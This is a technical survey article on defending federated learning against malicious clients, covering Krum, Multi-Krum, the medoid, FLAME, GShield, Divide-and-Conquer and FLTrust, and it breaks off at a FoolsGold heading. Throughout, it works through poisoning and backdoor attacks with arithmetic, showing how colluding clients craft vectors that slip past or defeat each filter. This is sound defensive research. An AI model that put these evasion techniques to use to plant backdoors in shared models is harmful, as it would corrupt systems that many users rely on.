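# Whole-vector filtering in federated learning: Krum and other defences that accept or reject each client's model as one vector

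## Federated learning, malicious clients and the model as one vector

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. A server sends the current model to participants, called clients. Each client trains its copy on its own data and returns the result, and the server combines these results into the next version of the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had mobile phones in mind, since typed messages and photographs are useful for training but often too private to collect. By 2019 Google was using the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in the classifier behind "Hey Siri", according to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019).

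The server never sees the training data, so it cannot directly check that a client trained honestly. An attacker who controls a client can return any numbers, and a server that simply averages the returned models will mix those numbers into the model that everyone receives. Whole-vector filtering is one family of defences against this. The server writes each returned model as one long list of numbers, scores each list, usually by its distance to the others, and rejects each outlier as a whole. The standard example is Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017).

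### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, and a typical round has five steps. The server selects clients, such as phones that are idle, charging and on wi-fi. Those clients download the current model, and each trains it on its local data. The server then aggregates the results, perhaps without waiting for slow clients, and updates the shared model.

In "cross-device" learning, the clients are phones or similar devices. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives 50 to 5,000 as the usual number per round, out of a population of a million or more, so a given phone will probably take part only once. In "cross-silo" learning, the clients are typically 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, and the same ones take part round after round.

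What a client computes depends on the algorithm. The simpler one is FedSGD, short for federated stochastic gradient descent. Write w for the global model, and suppose client i holds mᵢ of the m training examples in the round. The client computes a gradient gᵢ, which has one number for each parameter and records how steeply the error on the client's data rises as that parameter grows. The server averages the gradients, weighted by the amount of data, and takes one step downhill with step size η:

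new w = w − η · Σ (mᵢ/m) gᵢ

The result is the same if each client takes the step itself, producing its own model wᵢ = w − ηgᵢ, and the server averages the models with the same weights. McMahan and colleagues used this equivalence to develop the second algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), in which each client can take many steps before sending its model. A client with 600 images that works through them five times in batches of ten takes 300 steps per round.

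This is done to save communication. On a standard set of handwritten digits, with the images shuffled evenly among clients, a convolutional network needed 626 rounds of FedSGD to reach 99% accuracy and 20 rounds of FedAvg with the settings just given. When most clients held only two of the ten digits, the gain was smaller, with FedSGD needing 483 rounds and FedAvg 229.

The choice between FedSGD and FedAvg also matters for a defence. A FedSGD vector is a noisy estimate of the gradient at a point that all clients share, which is the case Blanchard and colleagues analysed. A FedAvg vector is the sum of perhaps hundreds of steps, and after the first step each client computes its gradient at a different point, so small disagreements between clients can build up. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, observed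 that long local training increases the variance of the updates clients send.

### From a network to a vector

A neural network keeps its parameters in layers, each holding one or more tables of numbers. Flattening turns all of these into one list. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, does this with a short loop that unrolls each table into a row and joins the rows end to end (*Source code for torch.nn.utils.convert_parameters*). A companion function cuts the list back into slices to restore the network.

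For example, the smaller digit recogniser of McMahan and colleagues takes 784 pixel values, passes them through two layers of 200 units, and ends in ten outputs, one per digit. Each unit has one weight per input, plus one bias. The first layer therefore has 784 × 200 + 200 = 157,000 parameters, the second 200 × 200 + 200 = 40,200, and the last 200 × 10 + 10 = 2,010. Concatenated, these parameters form a vector with d = 199,210 coordinates.

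Some layers occupy far more of these coordinates than others. The convolutional network from the same experiments has 1,663,370 parameters. One fully connected layer has 1,606,144 of them (97%), while the two convolutional layers together have 52,096. García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues note in *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (2025) that such an imbalance is normal for convolutional networks.

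Once flattened, each client's model is a point in d-dimensional space. The distance between two models is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Layer boundaries do not affect the calculation.

Some papers apply this to the models themselves and others to the updates, where client i's update is uᵢ = wᵢ − w, the trained model minus the global model it started from. For distances between clients the choice makes no difference. If all clients started from the same w, then

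wᵢ − wⱼ = (w + uᵢ) − (w + uⱼ) = uᵢ − uⱼ

and the shared starting point drops out. Lengths and angles are another matter. Take a model with two parameters, w = (10, 0), and two clients whose updates are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The updates have length 1 and point in exactly opposite directions. The models are (10, 1) and (10, −1), each about 10.05 long, with an angle of roughly 11 degrees between them. In both descriptions the distance is 2. Krum, which uses only distances between clients, will therefore pick the same client either way, while a method that compares lengths or directions needs the updates if it is to see the disagreement at all.

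The cancellation depends on the clients starting from the same global model. In asynchronous training, the server applies each result as it arrives, so clients can start from different versions of the global model. The distances between their models then include the difference between those versions.

### What a malicious client can do

A malicious client can send any vector. Researchers often call such a client "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for a machine that behaves arbitrarily, whether through malice or a fault. Blanchard and colleagues assume the worst case, in which malicious clients know the server's rule, see the honest clients' vectors before choosing their own, and can coordinate.

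*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who has taken over one or more participants, for example through malware on a phone. The attacker controls the local data, the training procedure and its settings, can alter the trained weights before sending them, and can change tactics from round to round. The attacker cannot change the server's aggregation rule or how honest clients train. An attack that tampers only with the training examples is called data poisoning. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a survey, uses the term model poisoning for attacks that alter the learning process directly. Model poisoning is stronger than data poisoning because the attacker can send vectors that no training run would have produced.

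Attacks also differ in their aims. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy or stops training from converging. A backdoor changes the model's output only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels cars correctly except for those with a racing stripe, which it classifies as birds, and a keyboard that completes certain sentences with a word the attacker chose. A model with a backdoor can still be accurate on its main task, so overall accuracy is a poor test for backdoors.

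### Why averaging fails

One malicious client is enough to take complete control of an average. Blanchard and colleagues proved this in a couple of lines. Suppose clients 1 to n − 1 are honest and send v₁ to vₙ₋₁, and the attacker wants the average to come out as some vector U. Client n sends

vₙ = nU − (v₁ + … + vₙ₋₁)

An attacker who wants the average of n vectors to be U can send nU minus the sum of the honest vectors. When the server adds up all n vectors, the honest ones cancel, and dividing the remaining nU by n gives U. For example, if nine honest clients send the number 1 and the attacker wants an average of −1, the tenth client sends −19. The sum is then −10 and the average is −1.

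Giving clients unequal weights, as FedAvg does, does not prevent this attack. For any fixed non-zero weights λᵢ, malicious client n can still make the aggregate equal U by subtracting the weighted honest sum from U and dividing the result by λₙ. Giving client n a weight of zero would stop the attack, but the server would have to know which client is malicious.

To make the average exactly U, the attacker needs to know the sum of the vectors the honest clients sent. An estimate is usually enough, because an error of e in that sum moves the average away from U by only e/n.

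Rearranging the same formula gives vₙ − h = n(U − h), where h is the mean of the honest vectors. The malicious vector therefore lies n times as far from the honest mean as the attacker's target U, which helps the defender. In the example, −19 stands out among nine 1s, and a server that looked at distances before averaging would have noticed it.

### Honest clients with different data

Honest clients seldom send identical vectors like the nine 1s. Each client computes its vector from a limited sample of data, so the vectors vary even if all the data is independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that every client draws from the same source. Real clients' data is mostly non-IID, because people type about different things and hospitals treat different patients. McMahan and colleagues note that if examples are assigned to clients at random, the local error each client tries to reduce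 equals the global error in expectation, but with non-IID data it may be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the global error.

*Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways in which clients' datasets can differ. Clients may hold different proportions of the classes, or their examples of the same class may look different, as when the same digit is written by different people. The correct label for the same input may vary between clients, and some clients may have far more data than others.

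Experiments mostly imitate differences in the mix of classes each client holds. An early method by McMahan and colleagues sorts 60,000 digit images by label, cuts them into 200 blocks of 300, and gives each of 100 clients two blocks, so that most clients have only two digits. This method can't vary the unevenness gradually, because the dataset is either sorted or shuffled. Hsu and colleagues made the unevenness adjustable by drawing each client's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of fractions that add up to one. As its concentration parameter grows very large, all clients end up with the same mix of classes, and as it approaches zero, each client holds a single class.

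They then trained with FedAvg, without attackers, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, divided among 100 clients with 500 images each. With five clients per round and one local pass over the data, accuracy fell to around 35% when the data was divided most unevenly, while a variant that adds momentum at the server stayed above 75%. Uneven data alone can thus greatly reduce accuracy, so a defence's low score on such data may not be due to an attack.

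Honest spread, meaning how far honest vectors lie from their own mean, therefore comes from both sampling noise and real differences between clients' datasets. Sampling noise falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size, but larger batches do not reduce the spread caused by dataset differences.

### Filtering, re-weighting and clipping

Since no fixed average works, the server has to treat some updates differently from others. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) sorts the published methods by whether the server filters, re-weights or modifies a client's update. It divides filtering into dimension-wise methods, which remove extreme values parameter by parameter, and vector-wise methods such as Krum, which remove whole updates. Clipping, which shortens any update above a certain length, is a kind of modification.

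In a toy example, four honest clients send (1, 1), (1.1, 0.9), (0.9, 1.1) and (1, 1), and a malicious client sends (1, 50).

| Defence | What the server does | What becomes of (1, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension-wise filtering (trimmed mean) | For each parameter, drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest | The 50 goes, the 1 stays |
| Whole-vector filtering | Scores each vector and keeps or drops it entire | Both numbers go |
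| Re-weighting | Multiplies each vector by a weight that reflects trust | With weight 0.1, it adds (0.1, 5) to the sum |
| Clipping | Shrinks vectors above a length limit, keeping their direction | With limit 1.5, it becomes about (0.03, 1.5) |

A trimmed mean can produce a combination of values that no client sent, whereas basic Krum returns one client's vector unchanged. But a defence that rejects a whole vector also discards anything useful in it.

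The categories overlap somewhat. Filtering is re-weighting with weights of zero and one. Bulyan, a later defence, first selects whole vectors with Krum and then trims the selected vectors parameter by parameter. Khan and colleagues put metric-based filters in a separate class, though these may also reject an entire client based on some derived quantity. One of them, FLDetector, compares each update with a prediction from earlier rounds. Krum needs no history or data at the server, but the server must be able to see every update in the current round in full.

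### The argument for filtering whole vectors

The case for whole-vector filtering rests on four premises.

1. Malicious clients are a bounded minority. Of the n clients whose vectors arrive in a round, at most f are malicious, and f is less than half of n. Krum's guarantee requires slightly more, 2f + 2 < n, so that with ten clients it covers at most three malicious ones.

2. Honest vectors form one cluster. Blanchard and colleagues state this in a strong form: honest vectors are independent draws from a single distribution centred on the true gradient. Dang and colleagues describe the looser version behind many robust aggregation rules, namely that honest updates are relatively concentrated.

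3. Harmful vectors lie outside that cluster. Equivalently, a vector inside it does little harm, whoever sent it.

4. One distance measures harm. A single number, computed over all d coordinates at once, is large for vectors that would damage the model and small for those that would not.

By the first premise, at most f vectors are malicious, so any group of more than f must include an honest one. By the second, the honest vectors are close together, and because there are many of them, they form a large, dense group that the filter can find. By the third, the server can remove the harmful vectors by discarding those far from that group. By the fourth, it can decide what counts as far without knowing what the individual parameters do.

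This argument does not require the server to identify the malicious clients. A malicious vector may pass the filter, provided that the filter forces it so close to the honest vectors that it changes the model in much the same way as they would.

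## How Krum chooses a vector

To find the dense group of honest vectors, the server needs to score each vector. Blanchard and colleagues first consider a simple score, the sum of a vector's squared distances to all the others. The server keeps the vector with the lowest score, so unlike averaging, this rule always returns a vector that some client sent. A lone attacker gains little from this rule, but two attackers working together can make the server return any vector they choose.

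### Why two colluding clients defeat the simple rule

Write V̄ for the plain average of all n vectors. For any vector U,

Σ‖U − Vᵢ‖² = n‖U − V̄‖² + Σ‖Vᵢ − V̄‖²

The last term is the same for every candidate, so the rule picks the vector nearest the plain average, which malicious clients can move wherever they want.

A lone malicious client has trouble exploiting this. If its vector lies at distance D from the honest mean, it moves the overall average only D/n towards itself, so it remains (n − 1)D/n away from that average. Some honest vector will be closer to the average unless D is small.

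A second malicious client removes the difficulty. Suppose the two want the server to return U, and let H be the sum of the honest vectors. One client sends U and the other sends (n − 1)U − H. All n vectors then add up to nU, so their average is U, and U has the smallest possible total because it equals the average.

For example, five honest clients might send the single numbers 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5, which sum to 5.6. Two malicious clients want the server to return −1. The first sends −1 and the second sends 6 × (−1) − 5.6 = −11.6. The seven numbers sum to −7 and average −1, so the rule returns −1. The server would never select −11.6, but the other clients' distances to it still affect which number the server selects. With more than two malicious clients, up to f − 1 of them can send remote vectors while the last one sends the vector they want chosen.

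### The subset of smallest diameter

The obvious fix is to ignore distances to remote vectors. Blanchard and colleagues considered a majority-based method that examines every subset of n − f vectors and chooses the one with the smallest diameter, which is the distance between its two most distant members. At least n − f clients are honest, so at least one subset contains only honest vectors, and any other subset must have a diameter at least as small to be chosen.

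This works on the attack above. The five honest numbers span 0.7, while any five numbers that include −1 span at least 2.2.

This rule requires the server to search too many subsets. There are only 21 for seven clients with two malicious, but 167,960 for 20 clients with nine malicious and about 3 × 10²⁶ for 100 clients with 33 malicious. The server would have to repeat the search every round. For a fixed malicious fraction, the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of clients, n, so Blanchard and colleagues rejected the rule.

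### Krum step by step

Krum is named after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire. It considers each vector together with its nearest neighbours, instead of searching for one best subset. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of vectors.
2. For each client i, it finds the n − f − 2 vectors closest to Vᵢ, not counting Vᵢ itself.
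3. It adds up the squared distances from Vᵢ to those neighbours. The sum is the client's Krum score, s(i).
4. It returns the vector with the lowest score. If several clients tie, it takes the one with the smallest identifier.

The server then updates the global model with that one vector and discards the other n − 1. For 100 clients, it computes only 4,950 pairwise distances, and the total work grows with n² times d.

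Counting honest neighbours mostly explains why the score uses n − f − 2 vectors. For each honest client there are at least n − f − 1 other honest clients, one more than its score requires. Honest vectors alone can therefore fill its neighbourhood, and a malicious vector enters only if it is at least as close as an honest one. Remote vectors like −11.6 no longer affect any honest client's score.

A malicious client has at most f − 1 accomplices. If n were 2f + 1 or less, those accomplices could fill its neighbourhood, and all the malicious clients could get zero, the best possible score, by sending the same vector. Krum's condition, n > 2f + 2, rules this out and leaves at least two places in every malicious client's neighbourhood that honest vectors must fill. The score of a malicious vector far from the honest ones therefore always includes at least two long distances.

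Blanchard and colleagues left open whether the condition could be weaker. A later variant, Krum\*, counts n − f − 1 neighbours instead. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) shows that this change raises the tolerance to any f below n/2, the most that any rule can achieve.

### An example with seven clients

The five honest numbers stay the same, and both malicious clients send 6. Here n = 7 and f = 2, so 2f + 2 = 6 is just below n and each score uses three neighbours.

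| Value sent | Three nearest neighbours | Squared distances | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 1.0 | 1.1, 0.8, 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 | **0.09** |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 1.2 | 1.1, 1.0, 1.5 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 6 (malicious) | 6, 1.5, 1.2 | 0 + 20.25 + 23.04 | 43.29 |
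| 6 (malicious) | 6, 1.5, 1.2 | 0 + 20.25 + 23.04 | 43.29 |

Krum returns 1.0. The honest mean is 1.12 and the plain average of all seven is about 2.51, so Krum does far better than averaging but doesn't recover the honest mean. Each malicious client's score includes one short distance, to the other malicious client, and two long distances to honest clients.

The malicious clients can still get their value chosen if they send a less extreme one. If both send 1.49, each scores 0 + 0.0001 + 0.0841, or about 0.084. This is lower than the 0.09 that 1.0 scores, so Krum returns 1.49. If both send 1.6, each scores 0.17 and Krum returns 1.0 again. In this example, the attackers can push the result almost to the largest honest value but not past it.

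The number of neighbours also affects which vector Krum chooses. With four neighbours, as in Krum\*, the lowest score moves from 1.0 to 1.1. With only one, the two clients that sent 6 would score zero and win. *Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent For Distributed Machine Learning With Adversaries*, a patent application by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2020), makes the number adjustable and suggests that a designer with strong suspicions could rely on fewer neighbours, ultimately just the closest one. Against colluding clients, however, using fewer neighbours weakens the defence.

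### What one vector costs, and Multi-Krum

Even with no attacker, Krum loses the noise reduction that averaging provides, because it outputs a single client's vector. Averaging k independent honest vectors divides the variance of their sampling noise by k, which is much of the reason for using many clients. If 20 honest clients each compute a gradient from three examples, the average uses all 60 examples, while Krum's output uses only three.

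Honest clients can compensate by using larger batches, though this takes more computation. Less noise also helps Krum because its guarantee holds only where the noise is small compared with the gradient. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) call this requirement the variance-to-norm condition in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*.

Multi-Krum reduces the waste by averaging m selected vectors, where the server's operator chooses m. It has two versions, which can give different results.

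In the version that Blanchard and colleagues first defined, the server runs Krum, sets the selected vector aside, and repeats this on the remaining vectors until it has selected m of them. They required n − m > 2f + 2. The seven-client example is too small to meet this condition, and it shows how the selection can fail as a result. The first run selects 1.0. Among the six vectors left, each score uses two neighbours, 1.1 and 1.2 tie at 0.10, and the tie-break selects 1.1 if the clients are numbered in the order of the table. Among the remaining five, each score uses one neighbour, and the two 6s score zero, so the third vector selected is malicious. The honest majority shrinks because the first two runs each remove an honest client while f stays at two.

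The second version computes the scores once and averages the m vectors with the lowest scores, so it is Krum when m = 1 and plain averaging when m = n. Blanchard and colleagues mentioned it in their first paper as an alternative that needs less computation, because repeated selection multiplies the work by m, but they had no proof for it. Their patent application uses this version, and it is what people now usually mean by Multi-Krum. In the example, m = 2 gives 1.05 and m = 5 gives 1.12, exactly the honest mean. With m = 6, the average includes one of the 6s and rises to 1.93.

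The best setting in the example is m = n − f, which keeps as many vectors as there are honest clients. This setting is riskier against a subtler attack. An honest client with unusual data can easily have a worse score than a malicious client that stays near the middle, and the server then discards the honest vector and averages in the malicious one. A larger m reduces noise but can let more malicious vectors into the average.

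Most people seem to accept that trade-off in practice. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) cite eleven papers as signs that practitioners prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, and point to several direct comparisons in which Multi-Krum was more robust and faster. They also present their robustness proof for Multi-Krum as the first. That claim needs some qualification, because *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* had already analysed a Multi-Krum\* in 2022, and Bareilles and colleagues define Multi-Krum with the same neighbourhood of n − f vectors, made up of the client's own and n − f − 1 others.

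### The 2017 experiments

The first paper on Krum contained only theory. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the conference version, added experiments, and the patent application describes their design. The experiments covered two tasks, sorting spam from legitimate email (the spambase dataset) and recognising handwritten digits (MNIST). They used a small fully connected network with two hidden layers and a four-layer convolutional network. Honest clients sent a single gradient each round, as in FedSGD.

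The malicious clients used one of two attacks. "Gaussian" attackers sent random noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 200 in every coordinate. "Omniscient" attackers computed an accurate gradient from the whole dataset, reversed it, and scaled it to a large length.

The first test used the spambase dataset, 20 clients and batches of three examples. With no attackers, averaging learned faster than Krum. When 33% of the clients were Gaussian attackers, averaging failed to converge, while Krum's error fell much as it had with no attackers.

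A second test measured how well larger batches compensate for Krum's noise. It compared Krum under attack by 45% omniscient attackers with averaging under no attack, recording the error at round 500 for different batch sizes. Krum was less accurate with small batches but matched averaging on both spam and digits once batches reached 20 examples. If this test also had 20 clients, then 45% means nine attackers, one more than Krum's own condition allows for n = 20. Krum's success would then be evidence only about this particular attack, because the theory doesn't cover that many attackers.

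The third test ran Multi-Krum with m = n − f on spambase with 33% attackers. It learned as efficiently as averaging did with no attackers. A further comparison included Krum, Multi-Krum and a hybrid that averages all the vectors with probability 1/t in round t and otherwise runs Krum. Without attackers, Multi-Krum was about as fast as averaging, the hybrid came next and Krum was among the slowest. With 33% Gaussian attackers, Multi-Krum did best of all the rules tested. The hybrid was about as robust as Krum in that test, but I would not rely on it because a single malicious client can control the first step. The hybrid always averages in round 1.

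A distance filter can easily detect both attacks. Even in a network with only 10,000 parameters, a Gaussian attacker's vector is about 20,000 long, and the attackers' vectors are as far from one another as from the honest group. The omniscient attackers know much more, but the enormous size of their vectors reveals them. So the experiments confirm that Krum rejects remote vectors, but they don't show how it copes with attackers who keep their vectors close to the honest ones.

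The reviewers had other complaints, which appear on the NIPS page for *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017). One pointed out that the datasets were small enough for a single machine, and that round 500 is early in training because even at a batch size of 100, a client has by then seen 50,000 examples, less than one pass through MNIST. The same reviewer asked how anyone would know to set m = n − f when the server doesn't know how many attackers there are, and wanted to see results for other values of m.

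Another reviewer voted against the paper because Krum performed so much worse than averaging when nobody attacked. The reviewer thought Krum was worth using only if at least a third of the clients were malicious, and that averaging would remain competitive at realistic failure rates. This objection is fair for machines that occasionally break, but it is much weaker for deliberate attackers, because one attacker can control an average and the experiments compared 0% with 33% and 45% without testing the low rates in between.

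## Other ways to score a whole vector

Krum scores a vector by its squared distances to its nearest neighbours. Other filters use different scores. Each score is based on an assumption about what honest clients send, and some of these assumptions contradict each other. Krum treats close agreement between clients as a sign of honesty, while FoolsGold, a defence from 2018, treats it as a sign of collusion.

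### The medoid and the geometric median

Krum's closest relative is the medoid, which is the vector, among those the clients sent, with the smallest sum of distances to all the others. This is nearly the simple rule that two colluding clients can defeat, except that the distances are not squared. The change matters a great deal. For two candidates U and W and a remote vector X, the triangle inequality gives

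|‖U − X‖ − ‖W − X‖| ≤ ‖U − W‖

so X can favour one candidate over the other by at most the distance between them, however remote X is. With squared distances, X's influence has no such limit. In the earlier seven-client attack, the squared rule returned the attackers' −1. The medoid of the same seven numbers is 1.0, with a total distance of 15.6 against 21.2 for −1.

The medoid rule relies on most clients' vectors clustering around a centre, and it discards all but one vector. It does not require f as an input.

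The geometric median minimises the same sum of distances, but it can be any point in space, including one that no client sent. It doesn't filter out any client. Each client pulls on the result with equal force, whatever its distance, so a malicious client always has some influence, though a limited amount. If four clients send (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the geometric median is (0, 0), while the medoid has to be one of the four. The medoid therefore keeps all of one client's noise, a drawback it shares with Krum.

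The name GeoMed can mean the geometric median, as in *FL-CLEANER* (Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira, 2025), or the medoid, as in other papers. Only the medoid is a whole-vector filter.

### Euclidean and cosine distance

Many later defences compare the directions of updates and ignore their lengths. The cosine distance between updates uᵢ and uⱼ is

c(i, j) = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

The cosine distance between two updates is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they point in opposite directions. If the server first scales every update to length one, the squared Euclidean distance between two updates is twice their cosine distance, so the two measures differ only in how they treat length.

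Euclidean and cosine distance can differ greatly. The updates (1, 1) and (10, 10) are about 12.7 apart in Euclidean distance but 0 apart in cosine distance. The updates (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) are only 0.02 apart in Euclidean distance, but their cosine distance is 2, the maximum.

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, argue for cosine similarity. Attackers can freely change an update's length, but changing its direction makes the attack less effective. Honest lengths also vary with local settings such as the learning rate. However, a cosine filter accepts an enormous vector if it points in the right direction, so defences that use cosine similarity usually need a separate step to control length.

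### Keeping the majority cluster

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021), a defence against backdoors, includes a step that filters whole vectors. The server computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients' models and passes the results to HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and labels the rest as outliers. HDBSCAN normally determines the number of clusters from the data, but FLAME sets the minimum cluster size to n/2 + 1, where n is the number of clients, so there can be only one cluster. The server keeps the models in that cluster and discards the rest.

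Some earlier defences split the clients into two groups and always discarded the smaller one, so they removed honest clients even when nobody attacked. Attackers can also exploit this rule by having some of their clients send random vectors as decoys. The decoys form one group, and the backdoored vectors join the honest ones in the other. FLAME sets a minimum group size, so both the decoys and the backdoored vectors should be outliers.

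FLAME's filter relies on more than half of the clients' models pointing in roughly the same direction. It requires an honest majority, though it does not have to be given the exact number of attackers. When exactly half the clients were malicious, it accepted every model.

After filtering, the server clips (shortens) any remaining update that is longer than the median length, averages the updates, and adds random noise. The noise is meant to erase any backdoor that got through, and filtering reduces how much noise this takes. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on network traffic from household devices, with 40 malicious clients out of 100. Noise alone removed the backdoor only at a level of 0.10, where accuracy on the main task fell to 54.2%. With filtering, 0.01 was enough, and accuracy was 80.5%. Adding clipping raised accuracy to 100%.

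They also compared FLAME with Krum under an attack that trains backdoored models to stay close to honest ones. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked 81.9% of the time with no defence, 100% with Krum and 0% with FLAME. Krum selected a malicious model on all three datasets in the comparison.

The filter itself was less accurate than these results suggest. On a word-prediction task with text from Reddit, every model it kept was honest, but only 22.2% of the models it discarded were malicious. Nguyen and colleagues call this figure a true positive rate, though by their formula it is the malicious share of the discarded models.

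A more careful attack defeated the filter. Eighty of 200 clients were malicious, and each used a different amount of poisoned data, which filled the gap between honest and malicious models. The filter kept every malicious model, and only a third of the models it kept were honest, so it discarded about 80 of the 120 honest ones. With the filter alone, the backdoor worked every time. The full system still reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0%, so clipping and noise must have stopped it.

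There is also some doubt about which vectors FLAME compares. Nguyen and colleagues write that scaling an update does not affect its cosine distances, which is true of updates, but their algorithm computes the distances between whole models. If the updates are short compared with the global model w, the cosine distance between two models is approximately

‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² / (2‖w‖²)

ignoring any difference along w itself. This is a rescaled squared Euclidean distance, and it does change when an attacker scales an update. In the earlier example with w = (10, 0) and two opposite updates, it gives 0.02, while the cosine distance between the updates is 2. *FLAIRS* (2023), which implements FLAME in hardware, uses the clients' "differential vectors" instead, which restores the property.

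The majority-cluster rule has been popular. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Gai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps FLAME's minimum cluster size of half the clients. Gai, Wang and colleagues consider cosine distance unreliable in very high dimensions, so they first compress the models to fewer dimensions.

GShield, by Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, instead learns what honest agreement looks like from early rounds. During these "safe rounds", the server splits clients into two clusters by cosine similarity, keeps the denser one, and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its similarity scores. In later rounds it keeps client i only if

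|simᵢ − μ| / σ ≤ z

where simᵢ is the client's similarity score and z is a chosen limit. The absolute value means that the server also rejects a client for being unusually similar to the others. GShield compares only gradients from the network's last layer, so it is not strictly a whole-vector filter, although it accepts or rejects each client's contribution as a whole.

Sameera K. M. and colleagues tested GShield against clients that relabel one class of examples as another. On one network-traffic dataset, with a quarter of the clients malicious and five safe rounds, the final model recognised 76.8% of examples from the attacked class. With Krum or FLAME, it recognised fewer than 1%. The gap was smaller on pictures of clothing, where the model recognised 92.3% with GShield, 80.5% with Krum and 85.0% with FLAME. In all these tests, the malicious clients joined only after the safe rounds had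 ended, as GShield requires. The experiments do not cover an attacker who is present from the start and could influence μ and σ.

### Projection on the main direction

Distances and angles between whole vectors add up differences over all d parameters, so noise in thousands of parameters can hide a small, coordinated push. Divide-and-Conquer, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed in 2021, looks for the push directly. The server samples a subset of the parameters, finds the direction v along which the clients' vectors vary most, and gives each client the score

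sᵢ = (v · (uᵢ − ū))²

where ū is the mean of all the vectors and v has length one. It discards the vectors with the highest scores and averages the rest. An honest vector, on this view, may be far from the mean as long as it is not extreme along v.

To move the average, malicious clients have to push in the same direction, which increases the variance along it. If a fraction ε of clients is at distance δ from the honest mean in that direction, the average moves by εδ and the variance grows by ε(1 − ε)δ².

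Suppose there are 1,000 clients, the server samples 100 parameters, and the noise in honest vectors has a standard deviation of 1 in each parameter. A fifth of the clients add the same displacement of length 4 to otherwise honest vectors. Honest vectors are then about 10 from the honest mean and malicious ones about 10.8. Individual distances vary by about 0.7 either way, so the two groups overlap heavily. But honest clients score about 1.6 on average along the displacement, and malicious clients about 11.

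Divide-and-Conquer finds this direction and filters in one pass, which attackers can exploit. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023) describes an attack that starts from a random vector b₁ of zeros and ones and its complement b₂, which has ones wherever b₁ has zeros. One malicious vector lies far out along b₁ and determines the main direction. Because b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular, malicious vectors along b₂ have almost no projection on b₁, so the filter removes the distant vector and averages in the others. The attack on the simple distance rule similarly used one client's remote vector to get another client's vector accepted.

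The remedy is to recompute the main direction after each removal. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) uses the same squared projection but removes vectors over several iterations, so a decoy can hide other malicious vectors only until the next iteration.

### Comparing with a trusted update

All the filters so far judge clients by one another, so a large enough group of attackers can define what counts as normal. FLTrust, by Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, avoids this by giving the server a small clean dataset of its own. The server trains on this data in every round and produces its own update u₀. Each client's trust score is the cosine similarity between its update and u₀, with negative values set to zero:

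TSᵢ = max(0, (uᵢ · u₀) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖u₀‖))

The server then rescales every client's update to the length of u₀ and averages them, weighted by trust score.

FLTrust is a borderline case of whole-vector filtering. It discards updates that point 90 degrees or more away from the server's own update and keeps all the others with reduced weight, so Khan and colleagues class it as re-weighting. It judges whether clients are honest by how closely their updates agree with the server's, and it doesn't need an honest majority. On handwritten digits, with 60% of clients malicious and an attack designed against FLTrust, Cao and colleagues measured an error rate of 4%, the same as plain averaging without attackers. An attack designed against Krum raised Krum's error from 10% to 90%.

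A server dataset of fewer than 100 examples was enough, provided that it did not differ too much from the clients' data overall. The server must still obtain those examples, which may be difficult where the data is private.

An update can also earn a positive trust score while pointing largely in a direction the attacker chooses. For example, an update at 60 degrees to u₀ gets a trust score of 0.5. After rescaling, its component along u₀ is half the length of u₀, and its component in a perpendicular direction of the attacker's choice is 0.87 times the length of u₀. Gai and colleagues found that a simple backdoor on CIFAR-10 worked 84.8% of the time under FLTrust, compared with 96.1% under plain averaging and 3.6% under FLAME.

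### FoolsGold and clients that agree too much

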